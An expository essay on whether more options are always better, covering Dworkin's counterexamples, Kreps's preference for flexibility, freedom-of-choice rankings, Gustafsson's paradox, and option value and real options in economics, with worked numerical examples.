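# Are More Options Always Better? Option Value, Its Critics and Its Use in Long-Term and AI-Governance Reasoning

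## The claim that an extra option cannot hurt

An option is something an agent can do or bring about if it chooses to. People commonly assume that an agent with more options is better off than one with fewer, or at least as well off. This assumption leads easily to the advice that anyone unsure what to do should keep their options open. People now apply that advice well beyond personal decisions, in arguments for preserving humanity, delaying powerful technologies, and preparing to regulate or halt the development of artificial intelligence. How far the advice holds in these cases depends on when the assumption is true.

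*Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes in philosophy, politics and economics from Pomona College, gives the everyday argument for that assumption: nobody has to take the additional option, so a person who does not want it cannot be worse off, and a person who does will be better off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality, gives a version for ideally rational agents in a 2008 blog post, *Harmful Options*. If an agent is doing X and somebody offers it an alternative Y that it knows to be worse, it can keep doing X. Yudkowsky presents this as an intuition, then says that it fails for agents who have to deal with other agents.

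An option set contains all the options open to an agent at one moment, of which the agent will take exactly one. Johan Gustafsson gives the example of insurance in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. Someone who must decide whether to insure faces the set {buy insurance, skip insurance}, while someone who has to insure faces only {buy insurance} and so has no choice. A combination of options can also be a member of the set. In *Do we have too much choice?*, Andreas Schmidt (2025) compares Clara, who can have a family or a career, with Sylvia, who can have either or both. Sylvia's set has three members: only a family, only a career, and both.

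Counting options can mislead, though. In Schmidt's example, César can pick one of two bottles of wine, while Tatiana can pick one of two well-stocked cellars. Each has two options, but Tatiana plainly has more choice. Saying that one person has "more options" is only meaningful if both people's options are described in the same detail.

### Rawls's version

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) applies the argument to political philosophy. He asks which principles of justice people would agree on from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from each of them who they are and what they want from life. People who do not know their own aims have no obvious way to tell which principles would serve those aims. Rawls answers that they can still rank arrangements by how much each gives them of the "primary social goods", such as liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, which help with almost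 any plan of life.

Some of these people may later discover that, for religious or other reasons, they do not want more of such goods. Rawls still thinks it rational for them to ask for the larger share, since nobody will force them to accept more than they want. The first edition (1971) also included the clause "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty", which Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006) reproduces. Rawls dropped that clause from the revised edition but kept the point about compulsion.

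He also assumes that the people behind the veil feel no envy, so merely knowing that others have more does not make them unhappy, at least while the differences stay within limits. This supports the argument because a person who leaves her own share unused could otherwise still suffer from seeing what other people do with theirs.

### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that more options are better may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

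People who say an extra option cannot hurt may mean only that it never harms the person who gets it. This is a weak claim, which can be true even if the option is worth nothing. For example, a diner who hates liver neither gains nor loses when a restaurant adds it to the menu.

People who say that an extra option cannot hurt may mean that having options has value beyond that of the option a person ends up taking. Schmidt calls the value of having options as such non-specific value. A new drug for vertigo has specific value because it treats vertigo, and its non-specific value is whatever it adds just by being another option. Someone can accept that options have non-specific value and still think that some do harm that outweighs it. Schmidt defends expanding choice far beyond what citizens of rich countries now have, but he allows that a society must sometimes give up choice for other things.

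Or they may be giving practical advice to keep options open under uncertainty. The question is then usually how much to pay for them. Suppose a traveller can buy a fixed ticket for £100 or a refundable one for £130. She exercises the option to cancel by returning the refundable ticket and getting her money back. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she will have to cancel, the refundable ticket costs her £117 on average, so the fixed ticket is the better buy. If the chance is 30 per cent, the refundable ticket costs £91 on average and is the better buy. A free right to a refund would do her no harm in either case, so she cannot use the no-harm claim to choose between the tickets. And if she never gets round to claiming refunds, she gains nothing from the extra £30.

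The advice is strongest when the alternative is irreversible, meaning that it can't be undone or that undoing it would be difficult or expensive enough to affect the decision. Schmidt points out that people's preferences and priorities change over a lifetime, typically by more than they expect. This is a reason to avoid irreversible commitments to things they may not want later, but it has no bearing on whether a shopper benefits from an eleventh brand of toothpaste.

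### Dworkin's challenge

Gerald Dworkin (not the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin) wrote the standard challenge to this view, *Is more choice better than less?*, which appeared in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy* (1982) and later became a chapter of his book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He begins with the spread of economists' methods into questions of social policy, from liability for accidents to criminal justice and health care. According to other notes from the course at Pomona College, standard microeconomics is committed to the view that more choices are always better. Dworkin uses counterexamples to argue that they are not necessarily better.

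Some of his examples concern the burden of deciding. Prenatal tests can reveal conditions such as Down's syndrome, and where the law permits abortion, parents must now decide something that used to be a matter of chance. They have to weigh the likely suffering of the child and the family against the value of life, and against their view of themselves as generous or selfish. Many find this terrifying, and they bear the burden whichever way they decide.

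Other examples concern responsibility. Once a person could have chosen differently, other people can hold her to account for the outcome, and they can pressure her beforehand to choose as they think she should. *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"* applies this reasoning to reproductive decisions. Nobody was to blame for a child's inherited disease when nobody could have prevented it. Now that parents can increasingly select against such diseases, some people call those who do not irresponsible, an accusation that the paper says should be made rarely. Richard Stith's *Her Choice, Her Problem* applies the point to people who turn an option down. A woman who refuses an abortion may face blame from her boyfriend or her employer, and a dying person who refuses assisted suicide may upset the relatives who provide the care. These arguments describe what can happen, but they include no estimate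 of how often it does or of how many people are glad to have the choice.

Dworkin also replied to Rawls, as *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) explains. Most people do not want the most extensive liberty for everyone. They want the law to restrict the freedom to take drugs, for instance, or to pollute. Rawls answers that nobody has to use a liberty. This misses the objection, because the principle under discussion gives everyone the same liberty, and someone who never pollutes a river may still live downstream of people who do.

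A defender of Rawls could reply that the principle covers only a list of basic liberties: to vote and hold office, to speak and assemble, to follow one's conscience, to hold personal property, and to be safe from arbitrary arrest. Pollution is not on that list, and drug use is at best a doubtful case. But free speech is on the list, and a devout person who will never blaspheme may still mind very much that the neighbours are free to. Rawls may be right that she should accept the liberty anyway, but he would need a different argument, since "you need not use it" does not address her complaint.

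Dworkin concludes only that more choice is not *necessarily* better. A few sound examples are enough to establish this, and they leave open that more choice is usually, or even nearly always, better. Schmidt lists Dworkin's article among works that endorse, or seem to assume, what he calls the Sufficiency View, on which expanding choice matters only up to a level not far from what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries enjoy today. That is a much stronger claim, and the counterexamples alone do not establish it. Schmidt and Dworkin have little to disagree about on whether an extra option can ever do harm.

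### What the everyday argument takes for granted

It helps to write the argument out. Let *v*(*a*) stand for how good option *a* is for the chooser, and *V*(*S*) for how good it is for her to face the option set *S*. If she simply takes the best member, *V*(*S*) is the largest *v*(*a*) in the set. Now add a new option, *y*:

*V*(*S* with *y* added) = the larger of *V*(*S*) and *v*(*y*), which is at least *V*(*S*).

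Adding an option cannot make a set of options worse, because the chooser's old favourite is still in it and still as good as before. This argument is valid if five conditions hold. If any of them fails, the new option may still do more good than harm, but one has to check, because the chooser's ability to ignore it no longer guarantees that it does no harm.

1. Examining the options and choosing among them cost nothing. Suppose an employer adds an eleventh fund to a list of ten pension funds, and reading its terms takes an evening that the employee values at £40. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that the fund would gain her £1,000, reading about it brings her £20 on average, and she should not bother. Leaving it unread costs her almost nothing, so the everyday argument survives fairly well wherever people can skip an offer without looking at it (psychologists disagree about how often large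 menus defeat them anyway). Parents whose doctor offers a prenatal test have no such way out, since turning the test down is already a decision.

2. The chooser picks well, and her preferences are stable. The formula equates the value of a set with the value of its best member, which is right only if she takes the best member. A woman decides after breakfast to eat less sugar, and she knows that at ten in the evening she will want biscuits. By her morning standards she is better off with none in the cupboard. By her evening standards she is worse off, so the example also raises the awkward question of which preferences should count.

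3. Other people do not react to the option's existence. Suppose that job applicants have no means of proving that they are in good health. An applicant's silence on the subject then tells an employer nothing. Now let applicants obtain a medical certificate and show it if they wish. The healthy ones show theirs, and the employer begins to treat silence as a bad sign. An applicant who would rather keep her health private has lost something, whether she produces the certificate or not. Green's class at Pomona spent most of its session on cases of this general kind, in which control over information about oneself turns out to be bad for the person who has it. Social pressure can do similar damage. A student on Pomona College's course remarked that a liberal college policy on drinking can leave students under unwanted pressure to conform.

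4. The old options stay as they were. The formula gives the old favourite the same value before and after the addition. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's post on the discussion site LessWrong, *SEQ RERUN Harmful Options*, a video game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun to play, even for someone who never took that route. The hard route has the same jumps and the same monsters as before. But the player used to be doing what the game required, and now she is putting herself to unnecessary trouble. Nobody else has to react for this to happen, which is what separates the case from the applicant's. The philosopher David Velleman's argument about a right to die turns partly on a change of this sort.

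5. Other people's use of the new option does not remove the old ones. The formula assumes that everything in *S* is still there once *y* has arrived. Take a shopper who likes to pay in cash. Payment cards appear, she declines to get one, and at first nothing changes for her. Then most other customers switch, handling cash stops being worth the trouble for the shops, and one after another they refuse it. She was free to ignore the card for as long as few people wanted it. No single customer who switched took anything away from her, and she could not have prevented the loss by choosing differently herself.

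## Why a larger set of options might be worth more than its best member

The everyday argument values a set of options by its best member, a rule economists call the indirect-utility criterion. Under this rule, if a person knows which of ten dishes she will order, the whole menu is worth exactly as much to her as that dish alone. This supports the claim that an extra option does no harm, but it gives nobody a reason to want an option she does not expect to take.

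Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) point out in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the criterion suits a chooser who cares only about what she ends up with. They give two reasons why someone who prefers *x* to *y* might still rank {*x*, *y*} above {*x*}. She may not be sure that she will still prefer *x* when she chooses, or she may value the freedom to choose. These two reasons can favour keeping different options.

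### Not knowing what one will want

Suppose a woman books her dinner at a canteen every morning. She can book the stew, book the salad, or leave the booking open and choose in the evening, all for the same price. In the morning, she thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or not hungry that evening. The numbers show how much she would enjoy her meal.

| Booking | If hungry | If not hungry | Average |
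|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Salad | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Either, chosen in the evening | 10 | 8 | 9 |

She eats only one dish, and on any given evening one of the fixed bookings would have done just as well as the open one, but in the morning she cannot tell which. The open booking is worth 9 to her and the better fixed booking 6, so she loses 3 by giving up the salad, even though it looks like the worse dish. She loses less as she becomes surer of her mood. If she is 90 per cent sure of being hungry, the stew averages 9.2 and the open booking 9.8, so she loses only 0.6.

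Now suppose the canteen adds fish, which she would enjoy at 7 if hungry and 6 if not. Fish averages 6.5, so she should book it if she has to commit in the morning. But adding it to an open booking that includes stew and salad gains her nothing, since she would not pick it in either mood. The best single option can therefore add nothing to a set, and here the two dishes that are worse on their own make the best pair. Someone who wants to keep her options open should look for options that suit different moods, which may not be the ones she would rank highest today.

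In general, let *p*(*m*) be the probability of mood *m*, and *u*(*a*, *m*) how good option *a* is in that mood. Then

*V*(*S*) = the sum, over all moods *m*, of *p*(*m*) × the largest *u*(*a*, *m*) in *S*.

She still takes the best member every time, but which one is best now depends on something she has yet to find out. Learning about the world, such as whether the stew is good today, can make an open booking valuable in the same way.

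In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps took a person's ranking of sets as given and asked when it could have come from reasoning of this kind. Under the indirect-utility criterion, the combination of two sets is exactly as good as the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combination to be better than both, as it is with stew and salad, and replaced the criterion with two conditions. The first is that a set must be at least as good as any smaller set it contains. The second is that if adding an option to a set gains nothing, adding it must still gain nothing after the set has grown. For example, if adding fish to stew and salad gains nothing, adding it to stew, salad and soup must also gain nothing.

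Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets both conditions chooses among sets as if she had a list of possible future tastes, valued each set by its best member under each taste, and added up the results. She need not have any such list in mind, and different lists can produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, largely removed that ambiguity by letting the members of a set be lotteries. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller set. An observer who sees only a person's ranking of sets still cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly that person would feel it.

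### Freedom as a reason of its own

On Kreps's account, the salad is worth nothing to the woman once she is certain she will be hungry. Many liberals would say she still loses something if the canteen takes it away. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a starker case, recounted in Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. Two people are starving. One has no food, and the other has food but refuses it for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is better off overall, though neither eats and neither doubts what he wants. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen therefore distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom, its value for its own sake, from its usefulness as a means.

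If freedom has value of its own, it would help to know which of two sets of options offers more of it. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking and assumed that it is transitive (if *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*).

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
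- Strict monotonicity: two options always offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: if neither of two sets contains a certain option, adding it to both leaves their ranking as it was.

Each looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which the set with more options always offers more freedom.

Two pairs, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, show why. By indifference, {*a*} and {*c*} offer equal freedom. By independence, they stay equal when *b* is added to both, so {*a*, *b*} equals {*c*, *b*}. In the same way, {*b*} equals {*d*}, and adding *c* to both makes {*c*, *b*} equal to {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} equals {*c*, *d*}, whatever the four options are. Swapping one option at a time turns any set into any other set of the same size without changing the amount of freedom.

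Next, by strict monotonicity, {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*}. Independence preserves this ranking when *c* is added to both, so {*a*, *b*, *c*} offers more freedom than {*a*, *c*}. Repeating this step with further options shows that every addition to any set increases freedom. A large set can then be compared with a small one by removing options from the large set until the two are the same size. Each removal reduces freedom, and the remaining set offers as much freedom as the small one, so the original large set offers more.

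Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this result. They called counting a "naive principle" and thought that at least one axiom had to be rejected. They doubted independence in particular, as van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. A traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If both can also take a red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, although the first can now choose between two kinds of transport and the second only between two colours of car.

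Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms in turn and reached a different diagnosis. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, two rankings survive: counting, and a trivial ranking on which all sets offer the same freedom. If adding the same option to two sets may also remove a difference between them, but never reverse it, then rankings that count up to a ceiling are allowed too. With a ceiling of three, for example, five options offer no more freedom than three. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that this is mainly due to the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. The example of the train and the cars supports this conclusion, because even under his weaker form of independence, adding the red car to two equal sets leaves them equal.

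Sen objects that Pattanaik and Xu leave out what people want. He holds that the freedom a set offers depends on how valuable its options are, so three terrible options need not offer more freedom than one good one. If we measure freedom by counting options, a patient who can choose among three painful, useless treatments has more freedom than a patient whose only option is a cure. Sen also rejects the idea that all sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Suppose you would have spent Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. Someone who orders you to read it reduces your freedom, but Sen finds it absurd to say that you are as unfree as if they had ordered you to read a matinee idol's memoirs.

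Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is but are not needed to measure how much of it she has. Someone who accepts this can say that the patient with three useless treatments has more freedom and that this freedom is worth very little. This coherently defends counting options as a measure of the quantity of freedom, but it gives up the idea that a longer list of options is better, which is usually why people want the measure.

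### Weighing quality and diversity

One fix is to say that a set offers more freedom only if it has both more options and a better best option. Neither the cure nor the set of three useless treatments then ranks above the other. This is better than ranking them wrongly, but it leaves a great many sets unranked.

Foster also describes a method that returns to Kreps's idea. It starts with a list of the preferences the person might turn out to have. Set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B* if, under every preference on the list, the best member of *A* is at least as good as the best member of *B*. If the list has only one preference, this is the indirect-utility criterion. If it has every conceivable preference, one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more. Kenneth Arrow proposed attaching probabilities to the preferences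 and averaging, which makes all sets comparable. Foster notes that if every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can lead back to counting. So one may see counting as the right method for somebody who has no idea what the chooser will want. People are rarely that ignorant, which may be why counting seems so plainly wrong in the patient example.

The difficulty is deciding which preferences to use. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If his freedom is measured by his current preferences, he is now as free as if he could still study medicine. Several economists have therefore turned to the preferences a person could reasonably hold, but they disagree about which those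 are. Costella thinks Bob's actual preferences are enough if they are used to judge whether an option lets him express what he cares about, which he can do by rejecting the option as well as by choosing it.

Other repairs use the variety of the options instead of preferences. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. This deals with the two cars, but van Hees objects that similarity comes in degrees. A blue train and a red bus differ less than a blue train and a glass of red wine do, but each pair counts as two groups. Another proposal is to measure the distance between the two most dissimilar options in a set. This implies that citizens who may express only the most extreme opinions have as much freedom of speech as citizens who may also express everything in between.

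Van Hees then tried to build distance into the independence axiom. If two sets offer equal freedom and the same option is added to both, the set further from that option should then offer more freedom. If one set already offers more freedom, it should continue to do so when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. He found that these rules lead to contradictions even in simple cases. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and an option's distance from a set is its distance from the nearest member. The sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom, since neither gives a choice. If 3 is added to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because 3 is further from 1 than from 4. If 2 is then added, {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}, because 2 is one week from the nearest member of each set. But under the same rules, adding 2 first and then 3 gives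 the opposite ranking. Measuring distance from the most distant member instead also leads to a contradiction.

Schmidt assumes a simpler compromise, in which every additional option adds some freedom and better options add more. He treats diversity as mostly covered by quality, since varied sets tend to contain more good options, or options that lead to further ones. Someone still has to decide how much weight each option gets, so people who disagree about what is valuable will also disagree about who is freer.

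### Carter's comparison with money

Schmidt takes the term "non-specific value" from the philosopher Ian Carter. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, describes Carter's thesis as the claim that freedom has value independently of the value of the actions it allows. Carter compares freedom to money. People want money partly for particular purchases, such as a Mozart recording or a bar of chocolate, but also for whatever they will turn out to desire later, even if they cannot say what they will buy.

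Carter's comparison with money shows that something can have non-specific value without being valuable for its own sake, since money is a means. The comparison also extends Kreps's reasoning to people who cannot list their possible future tastes. The woman at the canteen knows the dishes and her possible moods, so she can work out what the salad is worth to her. A school-leaver deciding whether to keep studying mathematics doesn't know which careers will exist in twenty years or which she will like, but she has some reason to expect that having more routes open will serve her better.

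The analogy with money is limited. Money is useful for unknown purposes because people can exchange it for nearly anything, whereas they can't trade the right to take up farming for a place at medical school. An option has more of the kind of value that money has the more different things it might lead to, so learning to read has far more of it than a new flavour of crisps, which leads to almost nothing else.

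### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson accepts that freedom of choice often helps people get what they want, but he denies that it is valuable for its own sake. Like Pattanaik and Xu, he argues that principles that look harmless individually conflict when combined. He takes his choice between buying insurance and skipping it and adds a third option, getting the same insurance free. Reasonable people can differ over whether to buy or skip, but any rational person prefers free insurance to both. In the table, "better" refers only to the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice a set offers.

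| Principle | What it implies here |
|---|---|
| Rational diversity: if one may rationally prefer either of two options, having both is better than having only one | {buy, skip} is better than {buy} |
| Dominated options: adding options that everyone must rationally like less than one already there is no improvement | {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free} |
| Harmless expansion: adding options never makes a set worse | {free, buy, skip} is at least as good as {free}, and as {buy, skip} |
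| Parity: no set with a single option is better than another such set | {free} is no better than {buy} |
| Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next | The comparisons above can be joined together |

{free} is exactly as good as {free, buy, skip}, by harmless expansion and the principle about dominated options. The three-option set is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}, so {free} is better than {buy}. But parity implies that {free} cannot be better than {buy}, because a person who faces either set has no choice.

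Gustafsson concludes that we should reject rational diversity. None of the other principles implies that any set is better than another, so rejecting it also means giving up the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. Anyone who wants to keep both has to reject one of the other principles, and philosophers have tried rejecting nearly all of them.

Thomas Hurka would drop the principle about dominated options. He sees agency as making a difference to the world, and someone with ten options makes more of a difference than someone with only the best of them, because she is also responsible for turning down nine. Gustafsson answers with an employee whose boss lets her choose any salary lower than her present one. She can now turn down many more options, but it is hard to believe that this adds any value to her life. His second argument begins with someone whose only option is free insurance. Adding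 two more free policies that differ from it in no way worth caring about surely adds no value. Making one of them worse until it is the paid policy, and the other worse until it is no insurance, adds no value either, so {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free}. Hurka's supporters could reply that turning down a near-copy expresses nothing while refusing to go uninsured does, but the salary example makes that reply look weak.

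Others might drop harmless expansion. If only options that one could rationally choose count, then {buy, skip} presents a real decision, and adding the free policy takes that decision away. Robert Sugden makes a similar point when he says that the smaller set calls for a significant choice and the larger one for a trivial choice. Gustafsson supposes that the free policy is only very slightly better than whichever of the others a person likes most. If losing the decision matters much, offering people this further good option would make their situation worse overall, and he thinks no liberal could accept that. A defender of the intrinsic value of choice can accept it, but she must then concede that an extra option, even a good one, can reduce that value.

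Sen's example of *Cymbeline* counts against parity. Gustafsson replies that Sen is talking about the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is broader than freedom of choice. The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that no set has only one option, since anyone free to do something is also free not to do it. Gustafsson avoids this objection by counting things that merely happen to a person as options, so compulsory insurance is a set with one member. Few people reject transitivity in this case, and Gustafsson can answer those who think the value of freedom varies with social context by holding the context fixed.

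Peter Jones and Sugden, who proved an earlier theorem of this kind in 1982, thought that such conflicts arise because people who value choice want two things: that a set serve many reasonable preferences, and that choosing from it be a significant act. Gustafsson says that his principles should then apply to the two values taken together, but this seems too hasty. {Free} serves people's preferences better than {buy} does, and neither involves any choosing, so {free} is better on the combined value and parity fails. A defender who values both things therefore has a principled reason to reject parity, and doing so looks like her best way to resolve the conflict. But part of what she values in a set is then how well its members suit people, which brings her much closer to the standard economic view than the claim that choice is good for its own sake would.

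Someone who fully accepts Gustafsson's argument can still accept Kreps's reasoning and the instrumental form of Carter's, because neither depends on choice being good in itself. Both give her a reason to sacrifice something for an option she will probably never use.

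## How option value is calculated

The woman at the canteen could estimate how much her open booking is worth. Since the 1960s economists have made similar estimates for larger decisions, first about public services and wild land, and later about firms' investments. They use "option value" and closely related terms for several different quantities, and the same project can have a different figure for each.

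### From Weisbrod's park to irreversible development

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered services such as national parks, hospitals and city transport, which people use rarely and unpredictably and which are costly or impossible to restart after closing. Many people who may never visit a particular park would still pay to keep the option of visiting, and Weisbrod called this willingness to pay "option demand". A park that charges only at the gate collects nothing from these people, so it may close for lack of money even though visitors and possible visitors together value it at more than it costs to run. Weisbrod argued that option demand could therefore justify a subsidy or public ownership.

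Later economists asked whether option demand was anything more than the expected benefit of a visit. Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to visit the park, and a visit would be worth £50 to her, so her expected benefit is £5. If she dislikes risk, she may be willing to pay £6 for guaranteed access, and economists in this tradition call the extra £1 option value. Option value can also be negative. If she would want to visit only in years when she has plenty of money, she would have to make a fixed payment even in years when money is short and she gets no benefit, so she may offer less than £5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes this kind of option value as static, related to risk aversion, and either positive or negative.

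Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed a different concept, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. In the simplest version of Arrow and Fisher's model, an authority decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land or preserve it. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. When the authority makes its first decision, it does not know what development and preservation will be worth in the second period, but it will find out before that period begins.

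Let *B* be the benefit of preserving the land in the first period, and let *D* and *P* be the uncertain benefits of having it developed or preserved in the second. If the authority preserves the land for now, its expected benefit over both periods is

- with learning: *B* + the average of (the larger of *D* and *P*);
- without learning: *B* + the larger of (the average of *D*) and (the average of *P*).

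Quasi-option value is the first figure minus the second. It is never negative, because an authority that has learned the truth can always do what it would have done in ignorance, and sometimes it can do better. The open booking at the canteen was worth more than the better fixed booking for the same reason. Unlike the older kind of option value, quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, so an authority that cares only about average returns in money has the same reason to count it. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which amounts to using the second figure and ignoring the first.

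### A worked example

Suppose a project will gain 100 with probability 0.6 or lose 80 with probability 0.4, and cannot be undone once built. In the next period, everyone will learn which outcome is the true one, even if nobody has built the project. Waiting a period multiplies all payoffs by 0.9.

- Building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.
- Waiting, learning the truth and building only if the project is good is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54.
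- Waiting and then building without having learned anything is worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2.

Quasi-option value is therefore 54 − 25.2 = 28.8. Compared with building now, waiting and learning avoids an expected loss of 32 but gives up 6, a tenth of the expected gain of 60, so the value rises from 28 to 54.

This project passes the usual cost-benefit test because its average return is positive. But the test compares building now only with never building, and here the builder can also build later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how to correct the test. A project's "simple option value" is the value of being able to build later, without learning anything in the meantime, compared with never building. Here it is 25.2. Building now is best only if its average return exceeds the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. The return is 28 and the sum is 54, so it is better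 to wait.

Quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake, so an opponent of the project can't justify delay just by showing that its quasi-option value is positive. If waiting multiplied payoffs by 0.4, quasi-option value would still be 0.4 × 32 = 12.8, but waiting would be worth only 24 in total, so building now would be better.

### Real options and the investment threshold

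In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm's opportunity to build a factory to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The firm may pay the construction cost and receive an asset of uncertain value, or it may wait. Economists call this kind of opportunity a real option. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's lost value as part of the cost of building.

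Dixit and Pindyck measure option value as the value of the firm's best choice when it may invest now or later, minus the value of its best choice when it must invest now or never. In the example this is 54 − 28 = 26, which is what the right to postpone would be worth to the firm. Fisher argued that this measure and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. Traeger, following a 2005 note by Mensink and Requate, shows that they agree only in special cases, for instance when the project's average return is zero. They differ here because a firm that expected to learn nothing would build now, which is worth 28, rather than wait, which is worth 25.2. Dixit and Pindyck's measure subtracts 28, while quasi-option value subtracts 25.2.

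In many real-options models the truth does not come out all at once. The value of the finished factory, *V*, goes up and down, and the firm watches it and can build at any time for a fixed cost, *I*. A simple rule would be to build as soon as *V* exceeds *I*. But a firm that builds at that point gains almost nothing, and it gives up the chance to see whether *V* falls. It does better to wait until *V* covers both the construction cost and the value of the option it will lose. In the standard case, the firm should build when

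*V* is at least *b* / (*b* − 1) × *I*,

where *b* is the solution greater than 1 of

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0.

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate, *σ* measures how much *V* fluctuates in a year, and *δ* is the yearly return, as a share of *V*, that the firm misses by not yet owning the factory. If *r* and *δ* are both 4 per cent and *σ* is 20 per cent, then *b* is 2, and the firm should wait until the factory is worth twice what it costs. If *σ* is 40 per cent instead, the firm should wait until the factory is worth about 3.7 times its cost. A higher *δ* makes delay more costly and so lowers the threshold. If *δ* is 10 per cent and *σ* is 20 per cent, the threshold is only about 1.3 times the cost.

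In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel let both the benefits and the cost of a project fluctuate. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until benefits were twice the cost, even under ordinary assumptions. The size of the effect is one reason the theory caught on, but a firm needs to use the threshold carefully because the formula assumes that the firm can observe *V* at no cost and that no rival will build first.

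### Four requirements for waiting to pay

Waiting is better in the worked example because the project is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, information will arrive, and someone will act on it. Each row of the table changes one of these conditions and nothing else.

| Change | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 54 |
| The builder can undo a bad project, for a total loss of 5 | 58 | 54 |
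| The payoffs are +50 and −5 | 28 | 27 |
| Only building reveals the truth | 28 | 25.2 |
| If the project is bad, someone stops it only 5 per cent of the time | 28 | 26.6 |

**Irreversibility.** If the builder can get out of a bad project for a total loss of 5, building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58. This is better than waiting because she receives the good payoff a period earlier, and the risk of a bad project lowers her expected payoff by only 2. Waiting is better again once the total loss from a bad project exceeds 15. The example also assumes that waiting closes off no options, which is often false.

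**Uncertainty.** Waiting is more valuable when the possible outcomes are further apart, even if their average stays the same. With payoffs of +50 and −5, building now is still worth 28 on average, but waiting is worth only 27, because it gives up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2. With payoffs of +140 and −140, building now is again worth 28, while waiting is worth 75.6, because someone who waits can take the larger gain and refuse the larger loss. If the builder already knew the outcome, waiting would only delay the payoff.

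**Information that will arrive.** The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, treats the opportunity to learn as a separate condition, since a decision can be uncertain and irreversible without becoming clearer over time. If building is the only way to learn more, waiting in the example is worth 25.2 and building now is better. Waiting without learning gains nothing unless the project improves with time, for instance because materials get cheaper.

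Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates two kinds of uncertainty about what a project will cost. A firm can only discover how difficult the work is by doing it, whereas the prices of labour and materials change whether or not it builds. In his example of the first kind, the first phase of a project costs $1, and there is an even chance that finishing it will take a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The usual test would reject it because its expected cost is $3, which is 20 cents more than it is worth. But the firm can pay for the first phase and abandon the project if it needs the second. This plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 40 cents on average, so the possibility of learning makes the project worth starting.

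Uncertainty about future prices, by contrast, favors waiting. In Pindyck's second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal probability. Building now earns 20 cents, while waiting and building only if the cost falls earns 60 cents on average. Anyone who argues for delay because the future is uncertain should therefore specify the kind of uncertainty.

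A builder who can only learn by building may still be able to start small. Suppose that building a tenth of the project in the worked example reveals whether the whole project is good, and that payoffs are proportional to size. The small start is worth 2.8 on average, and building the other nine tenths next period if the project is good adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6. The total is 51.4, nearly as much as waiting would be worth if the builder could learn the same thing without building. The basic Arrow-Fisher-Henry model allows only full development or none, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of its conclusions need changing when partial development is possible.

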